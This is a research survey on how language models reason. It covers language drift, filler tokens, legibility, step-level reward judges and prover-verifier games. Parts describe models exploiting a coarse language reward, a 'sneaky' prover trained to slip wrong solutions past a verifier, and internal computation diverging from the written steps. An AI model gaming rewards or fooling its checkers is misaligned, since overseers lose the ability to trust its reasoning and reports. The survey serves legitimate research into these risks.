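R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, V3-Base, rather than from random weights. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages in it also contained answers by OpenAI's models. According to the team, R1-Zero succeeded because V3-Base could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

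Human text gave R1-Zero its first successes, as human games did for AlphaStar. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, a GRPO group of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, whereas a group from a model with random weights would almost never contain one.

R1-Zero's reasoning also kept many human habits. It says "Wait", as people do when they notice a mistake. In an excerpt that DeepSeek presents as the model's "aha moment", it squares both sides of an equation, stops, and goes back to check its steps, as a good student might. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason very well without worked solutions in its final stage of training, but much weaker evidence that the model found ways of reasoning that people don't have. Guo and colleagues suggest only that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential"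 beyond what people currently know.

### Whether mixing languages helps

If mixing languages helped R1-Zero reason, forcing it to use one language would handicap it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that reason in both Chinese and English. Preventing the models from switching languages lowered their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help or hurt. Using its predictions to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

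These models had already learned to switch languages, and Li and colleagues prevented it only while the models were answering. In DeepSeek's ablation, the model trained under the constraint and could adapt to it, which may be why its performance fell so little.

Mixing may also matter less than which language a model ends up using. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models that had learned from R1's outputs, and restricted the scripts the models could reason in. On Hindi puzzles, making the models reason in the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by 44% to 115%. The models also did better on Arabic and Japanese puzzles when they reasoned in Latin letters or Chinese characters. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, they did best in the language's own script, and about as well when they could choose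 freely. Allowing Latin letters and Chinese characters together was no better than allowing just one of them, though it should have been if mixing itself helped.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analyzed more than 80,000 chains of thought. Correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mostly in English and when switches between languages preserved the meaning, while very frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. This doesn't establish that frequent switching causes errors, because Wang, Lange and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, which models get wrong more often anyway.

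### Drift towards English

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it stop reasoning in the language of the question. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports an experiment with a small Llama model and grade-school arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. After training with GRPO, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. The model occasionally tried reasoning in English, which produced correct answers more often than Ukrainian did, and GRPO rewarded every token of those correct answers. Adding a language reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy.

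The same Llama model kept reasoning in Chinese when it trained on Chinese problems, and its accuracy still rose by 7.4 points. The reasoning language also depended on problem difficulty. A small Qwen model kept 94% of its words in Korean when it trained on easy Korean problems, but only 14.5% when harder problems were added.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found that harder problems can look easier when a model drifts out of the language it was told to reason in. They told a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs to reason in Swahili. On the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, it did so in 90% of its answers and got 4.5% right. On the next level up, it reasoned in Swahili only 2% of the time and got 35.7% right.

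In all these cases the model moved towards a human language it knew well, which would make its reasoning easier for an English reader to follow. Requiring it to reason in Ukrainian or Swahili therefore lowers accuracy mostly because the model is weak in those languages, so the drop is poor evidence that human-readable reasoning limits performance.

### Satisfying the reward without changing the reasoning

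A model can exploit a language reward if the software that measures language is too coarse. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined M-Thinker, a training method that combines a language reward with a second reward from a stronger model acting as a judge. The language detector judged each response as a whole, so the trained model learned to include enough of the target language to pass while still relying on Chinese and English words in much of its reasoning. M-Thinker scored 38.2% when the paper counted only correct answers with at least 80% of their steps in the target language, and 22.9% when the requirement was 95%.

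*AdaMame* (2026) found the same weakness in a smaller model. Two versions trained with M-Thinker mixed languages in 70% and 82% of their chains of thought, compared with 57% for the original model. A chain of thought could switch languages often and still get a perfect score on the usual measure, which depends only on the main language.

Even a chain of thought in a single language may not match what happens inside the network. Wang, Lange and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes the internal state at each layer into tokens as if that layer were the last. When their largest model worked on Hindi puzzles, the decoded tokens were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers.

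How developers introduce a language requirement also affects how much accuracy the model loses. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, using a model with 8 billion weights. When rewarded only for correctness, the model averaged 40.0% accuracy and reasoned mostly in languages other than that of the question. Adding a simple language reward got it to use the right language but reduced its accuracy to 31.8%.

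Their own method reached 38.3%. The model first learns to imitate English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a small bonus if the share of its steps in the target language meets a threshold, which starts at 10% and rises towards 95% as the model succeeds. When the team replaced this gradual schedule with a bonus that grew with the share of target-language steps, accuracy was only slightly better than with the simple language reward. So the same requirement lowered accuracy by about eight points when training imposed it abruptly, but by less than two when training introduced it slowly.

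### Prose that is hard to read

Text written in one language can still be hard to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied features of English that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), rare word combinations, and long distances between words that belong together. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

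All nine used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". Most also put grammatically linked words farther apart and strung more nouns together. The human text is a loose match for the chats, because it comes from film and television subtitles, and a closer match for the essays, because students wrote it on the same topics.

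As a second check, the team translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The original sentences generally had more of the difficult features than the translated versions. Some of this gap arises because machine translation tends to make any text plainer, but sentences from the small Llama models changed much less. In the Olmo family, the gap was larger for the instruction-following version than for the base model, and larger still for the version trained to reason.

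Clark and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers, together with pressure to use fewer tokens, favour dense writing. To test the effect of that pressure, they trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to drop the optional "that" nearly every time, whereas people keep or drop it depending on the context. It did the same in phrases it hadn't been trained on, but only one of four unrelated constructions showed a similar effect. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's style, but it doesn't show that clear writing lowers a model's score, because both versions of each sentence counted as correct. A length penalty also can't explain R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning, since R1-Zero had none and its answers kept getting longer.

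The Physics arXiv Blog's (2026) headline for its account of this work, *AI writing has become harder to read*, goes further than the data, because Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers or follow AI writing over the years. Their one direct comparison between a frontier model and its successor contradicts the headline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference exceeded the margin of error in eight of them. Anthropic evidently made the newer model's prose easier to read, though the study did not measure whether this reduced its accuracy.

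## Experiments that add, remove or scramble the written steps

Written steps give a language model more computation and intermediate results to read back, but a wrong step can lead it to a wrong answer. Researchers try to separate these effects by changing or removing the steps and measuring how this affects the answers.

### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. Describing a face, for example, makes them worse at picking it out from similar faces. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested AI models with and without an instruction to reason first, on six tasks where psychologists had found such an effect.

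One of the tasks uses strings of letters that follow hidden rules. These fifteen strings all follow the same rules:

- Starting with D: DGBDC, DGQQR, DGQQUC, DGUMQQR, DGUMQR, DGUMUMR, DZGBDMR, DZZGR
- Starting with F: FDMQQR, FDMQUQC, FDMUMR, FDMUXDC, FDQMUMR, FDQXDC, FDXDC

DGBDQC also follows the rules, which come from a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is valid if it spells out a path from start to finish. One diagram that fits all fifteen strings allows a Q just before the final C, as in FDMQUQC, so DGBDQC is DGBDC with that Q added. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned about this string in writing, it wrongly wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC for having six.

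The full test had 4,400 such questions from 100 diagrams, and guessing would get half of them right. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also did worse with reasoning, by 2 to 9 points.

The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before it answers, so Liu and colleagues compared its score of 57.7% on a subset of the questions with the 94.0% GPT-4o scored when answering directly. But GPT-4o scored only 62.5% when it reasoned in writing, so most of the drop appears even without changing models.

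Reasoning also lowered the scores of all six models on a face-matching task, though for one the drop was within the margin of error. In a third task, models learned the labels of ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback. A simple rule gave the right label for eight of the ten, while the license plates identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it usually got stuck at eight out of ten, the score from following the simple rule. When firmly prompted to match license plates, it learned as fast with reasoning as without. The harm therefore came from the kind of rule it looked for rather than from writing out its reasoning.

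The effects were mixed on the other three tasks. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It usually helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, a task people find hard because they can't remember all the features. It made no clear difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement.

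These models date from 2024. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 questions that people find easy, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics fell by 26.7 points, but that category has only five questions, so the drop equals little more than one question.

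Inferring rules from examples may be a more general weakness. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of games and asked them to work out the rules. In a version of chess, some pieces moved normally and others had invented moves, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models found over 90% of the normal rules. On one of the invented rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The team found similar gaps in poker, dice and blackjack.

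Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how errors build up. If e is the distance between the current belief and the truth, a reasoning step changes it to

new e = (1 − γα) · e − γ · noise,

where γ is how far the step moves the belief and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the actual problem. With γ = 0.5, a perfectly aimed step (α = 1) halves the error, apart from noise. A step that pursues a misleading question (α = −0.5) increases it by 25%, and ten such steps in a row multiply it by about nine. This matches GPT-4o's mistake with the letter strings, where a false statement about length decided the answer.

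The comparison is less fair than Liu's because it is between different models. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was also both one of the models tested and the judge of whether a model had found the right rule.

### Dots in place of reasoning

If written steps help only because of their content, a model should gain nothing from writing a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by training a small model, with 34 million weights, from scratch on two puzzles. In one, the model gets a list of numbers and must say whether it contains three whose digits, in every position, add up to a number ending in zero. In the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the last three work, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

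The model scored 66% on lists of twelve three-digit numbers when it answered immediately, which was close to chance, and 100% when it first produced a row of dots. It scored 78.7% on the other puzzle with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples contained written solutions with steps that were independent of each other, so the network could do them all at once. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, or on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the dots were mostly useless. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also gained nothing from filler.

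Dots give a network more computation but no more serial depth, which is the number of steps it can compute one after another before writing its next token. All the dots pass through the same layers in parallel, whereas each step in a real chain of thought can build on the words already written. Dots should therefore help with problems that split into parts that can be solved in parallel, but not with problems such as tracking a long series of swaps.

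Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics questions without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when he put a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found much larger gains on some tasks. Filler raised accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" from 54% to about 72%. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less.

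Brauer and colleagues also showed that the models do relevant work at the filler dots. When they copied the internal state at the dots from one question into the same positions in another, which had a different fact but the same number to add, the model gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases. They also decoded the internal state and found that the intermediate results for the equations appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared in the internal state just before the model wrote it. So a model can do some reasoning without readable words, but not in the same way as when it writes out the steps.

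### Reasoning copied from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, kept the steps but made them irrelevant. They trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The steps came from A*, a standard search procedure that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each step names a cell and gives these two distances, so software can check whether it is valid.

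The models had about 380 million weights and learned from 500,000 mazes. Some learned only the final paths, some learned the correct search record followed by the path, and some learned a record from a completely different maze followed by the correct path. The percentages show how often each model found a legal path to the goal:

| Training mazes | Steps in training | Wilson mazes | Drunkard's Walk caves | Searchformer-style caves |
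|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style | From another maze | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

(Wilson mazes have no loops. The two kinds of cave can have loops and open spaces.)

Models trained on irrelevant steps did far better than models trained without steps, and on most tests better than models trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths made valid steps less common among correct answers. In the model trained on correct records of Searchformer-style caves, accuracy on such caves rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a fully valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

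Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content. Accuracy fell when they replaced some of the correct records with irrelevant ones, then recovered as the share of irrelevant ones approached 100%. Irrelevant records may also act much like dots, giving the network room to compute the path internally. Correct records might then do worse because the model has to reproduce thousands of tokens of search, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer.

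The team used small models because nobody can check this properly in a large one like DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is ambiguous prose and whose training data isn't available to outsiders. But small models may also behave differently. These had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained only on mazes, whereas a large language model has learned from trillions of words that what comes next usually depends on the meaning of what came before. Training on irrelevant records also encouraged the small models to ignore them. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from steps whose content is useless, but not that R1 ignores the content of its own steps. The team got largely consistent results when they retrained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights, although that model was also trained on irrelevant records before its test.

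*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and compared how much each kind raised accuracy with how easy people found it to follow. R1's own reasoning raised accuracy the most, but people rated it the hardest to predict and understand. Correct steps generated by a simple algorithm were the easiest to follow and raised accuracy the least. Summaries of R1's reasoning came in between on accuracy and were easier to read than the original. R1's reasoning is also much longer than the summaries, so the extra accuracy may come from its length or detail, and the results don't show that legibility itself lowers performance.

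### Human-like structure and human-like effort

Some of the ways people organise their reasoning do help models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as setting goals, checking a step and working backwards from the answer, and looked for them in records of models' reasoning and transcripts of people thinking aloud. The first version of the study had 171,485 records from 17 models and 54 human transcripts, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*. The current version has about 192,000 records from 18 models and 1,346 human transcripts.

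The models used nearly all the elements but managed them differently. They usually started building a solution before working out what the problem involved, and on open-ended problems they monitored their own progress less than people did. In one checkerboard puzzle, a person gave a short argument based on the squares' colours. R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates one at a time, before reaching a similar idea.

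The team then wrote prompts that told models to follow the structure of successful reasoning. For a moral dilemma, the prompt told the model to identify the conflicting values first, then list possible resolutions, then work out where each would lead. These prompts raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points on open-ended problems overall and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. Weaker models became less accurate, and according to The Decoder, some lost up to 70% on certain well-defined tasks.

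These gains are evidence that imposing a structure people can follow doesn't have to hold a model back. They don't show that copying people caused the improvement, because the instructions came from reasoning that had succeeded, including the models' own. Dilemmas also have no answer key like an arithmetic test's, so their scores depend more on the grader.

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT gave people and models the same seven types of problem, and measured how long people took and how many tokens the models wrote. The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* reports that the problems that took people longer also took models more tokens, both within each type and between types. Arithmetic was the easiest type, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids were the hardest.

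In the maze experiments, by contrast, the length of a model's reasoning had almost no linear relationship to how much searching a maze required. The difference may be due to familiarity. The rank correlation between the Wilson model's reasoning length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on the kind of maze it had trained on, where 1 would be a perfect match, but 0.02 on Searchformer-style caves. On empty grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

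A problem that needs more steps will take longer by almost any method, so similar effort is weak evidence that models and people think alike. De Varda notes that the models' reasoning often contains errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation doesn't happen in language. But there is some evidence that strategies converge as well as effort. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits people and models with the same small set of behavioural measures, and reports that extended reasoning moves the models' strategies closer to people's.

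### What counts as a direct answer

Researchers measure how much written reasoning helps a model by subtracting its accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it reasons first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found a problem with direct-answer accuracy, which is that many models reason in writing even when told not to. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined. When they told 29 models never to show any working, the models still gave long answers to a third of grade-school arithmetic problems.

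The team therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model for only the result. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working. They tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, on 398 competition mathematics problems with its reasoning mode switched off. Its accuracy with written reasoning was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers.

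The difference arises because 79% of Qwen4-Max's requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and every long answer in a sample contained reasoning. If the long answers already have the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% can improve, so the predicted gain is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit more from reasoning. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more. On competition mathematics, stronger models gained much more than weaker ones when Ariel and colleagues used forced answers as the baseline, but hardly any more when they used requested answers. Forced answers aren't a perfect baseline, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb some models for other reasons. The leading models of three major developers no longer let users switch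 reasoning off, so anyone testing them has to find another way to get a direct answer.

This affects some of the experiments above more than others. In the letter-string task, Liu and colleagues limited direct answers to ten tokens, so the models had almost no room to reason and the drops are probably real. Tang set no such limit on the standard versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If those models wrote out some reasoning anyway, the gain of about three points from extended reasoning understates how much written steps helped.

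## Training models to write solutions that others can check

When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded their maze-solving models only for correct paths, fewer of the search records the models wrote were valid. A developer who wants reasoning that others can check may therefore have to reward more than the answer. The earliest experiments that did this rewarded individual steps, and later ones rewarded whole solutions that a weaker model could judge correctly.

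### Judging solutions step by step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what an outcome reward can miss. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers reached the correct answer, 12, but wrote in its solution that "there are 2 days in a day".

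The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measured how often a model gave a wrong final answer and how often it reached a correct one through at least one wrong step, which only a human reader could detect. They trained one version of the model to imitate the human solutions that come with the problems. Another version was given five worked examples and otherwise learned only from whether its final answers were correct.

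They also trained two judges, networks that estimate whether a solution is right. They trained the outcome judge on final answers and the step judge on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake, if any. For every test problem, the model generated 96 solutions, and the team picked one using a judge or by taking the most common answer.

| Model's training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
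|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The step judge beat the outcome judge by less than a point on both measures. That difference is too small to mean much, since the 4.4% figure could range from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on how many annotators must agree that a step is wrong. The human solutions made a bigger difference. The model that imitated them got about as many answers right as the one trained on outcomes, and its reasoning had far fewer mistakes.

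The outcome judge was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its outputs matched human step labels more often (85% of the time) than they matched final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

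In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems, taken from a set of competition questions called MATH. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with the DeepMind team's 1,560 labelled solutions.

Their step judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Three steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give 0.94. If the last step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.19, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The rule also slightly favours short solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give only 0.54.

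A model built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution the step judge rated highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The team also tried 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The step judge selected a correct solution for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for a simple vote.

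These two judges were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models. They used the large step judge in place of human labellers, which let them label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels still produced a clearly better judge. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution they added only the location of that mistake. The location is valuable on hard problems because nearly every attempt contains an error, and a judge learns very little from the label "wrong".

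Lightman and colleagues describe the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method also performed better. They think Uesato's team saw almost no difference because it had so few step labels. A smaller experiment by Lightman's team supports this explanation, since the advantage of step labels grew with the amount of data.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

Lightman and colleagues used their judge only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Uesato and colleagues did use judges as a source of reward in training, and the step judge had no advantage. The model trained with it got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with the outcome judge.

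A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in selection. In one of Lightman's problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the two bags end up the same is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice gave away. One solution overlooked one of those two balls and got 1/6, and the step judge accepted it. In selection, this mistake leads to one wrong answer, but in reinforcement learning it would reward careless counting as much as careful counting, which would teach the model to count carelessly.

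DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. Besides the risk that a model exploits the judge, *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale.
- Retraining the judge to prevent exploitation takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

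The DeepSeek team still considers step judges useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but says that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. It also says that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

Step labels don't have to come from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several cheaper methods, including Math-Shepherd (2023), which has a model continue a partial solution several times and rates the latest step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. Lightman's labellers could reject a step for being unreasonable as well as for being wrong, which risks imposing the ceiling that Silver and Sutton warn about. But Math-Shepherd would give a high rating to a step that no person understands if it leads to correct answers.

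Cheaper labels don't prevent exploitation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step judge is still a learned model, so it brings back the weaknesses that developers had avoided by checking final answers with software.

### The prover-verifier game

A step judge rates which steps are good, but not whether anyone else could have spotted the bad ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models with the goal of making bad steps easier for others to spot. Their method needs only problems with known answers, not labels on steps.

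The game has three roles, played by two models. A small language model, the verifier, reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. A much larger model, the prover, writes the solutions. Half the time the prover is instructed to be helpful, and it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The other half, it is instructed to be sneaky, and it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

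Kirchner and colleagues define a checkable solution by two conditions:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from any other prover of the same type that is trying to fool it.

The verifier must be sound, so it can't accept everything, but also complete, so it can't reject everything. The team proves that, in an idealised version of the game, both conditions hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing strategy. Real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, so in practice the aim is a verifier that is right most of the time and hard to fool.

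Training used grade-school problems like those in GSM8K, split into one half for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round went like this:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts from its original weights and learns by reinforcement learning, in both roles, against the new verifier.
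3. The new prover's solutions, helpful and sneaky, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. One late solution is for a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which it rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Everything else in the solution looks fine, so a verifier has to check the arithmetic to catch the mistake.

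The exact reward matters for what follows. For each problem, the software takes a batch of solutions and subtracts their average verifier score from each one's score. A solution below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution above the average gets its score as a reward if the answer suits the prover's role, and as a penalty if it doesn't. The rewards for four made-up solutions would be:

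| Verifier score, relative to average | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | Correct | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution in the third row gets a lower reward than the wrong one in the second row. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed different styles, which a verifier can tell apart without learning to check the mathematics.

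### The legibility tax

For comparison, the team trained the same prover only to get correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. The prover trained in the game was less accurate, but its solutions stayed readable. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

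Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, using a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones, and collected 15,983 judgements. People became slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, especially on problems that prover couldn't solve reliably. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the original model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

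This is good evidence that training against a small verifier can help human readers, who played no part in the training. But a 45-second limit penalises long solutions as well as confusing ones. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read even if every line is clear, and the experiment doesn't show how well readers would have done with more time.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged them less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that mistakes that fool a small model also fool people. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, and the team calls the pilot potentially flawed.

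The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about useful concepts and notations. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The team suspects that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poor settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

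The 20-point gap was measured in one training setup, and legibility need not reduce accuracy by that much in general. The reward gave priority to convincing the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers also shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful one lost accuracy towards the end of each round. In addition, the prover had to work out the problem and explain its answer in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two may have limited accuracy, and suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the result.

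### A separate model for the explanation

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, first trained a model, the solver, only to get correct answers. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator takes the prover's place in the game. In its honest role, it must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

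The results on 1,024 test problems were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappears, mostly because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the pair could hardly have scored much differently from the solver alone. The experiment does show that a translator can learn to satisfy a verifier without changing the answer. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed longer to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which is some sign that the verifier was improving.

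It is still unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, but did not test them with human readers. The experiment also used small, old models, with Llama 2 (7 billion weights) as solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier.

The 22.3% accuracy is a poor estimate of what an ordinary game can achieve. Kim and Lee did not let that prover reason before writing its proof, and they say this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately first and then reward only the solution it presents. If its accuracy rose to around 57%, a single model would do as well as two.

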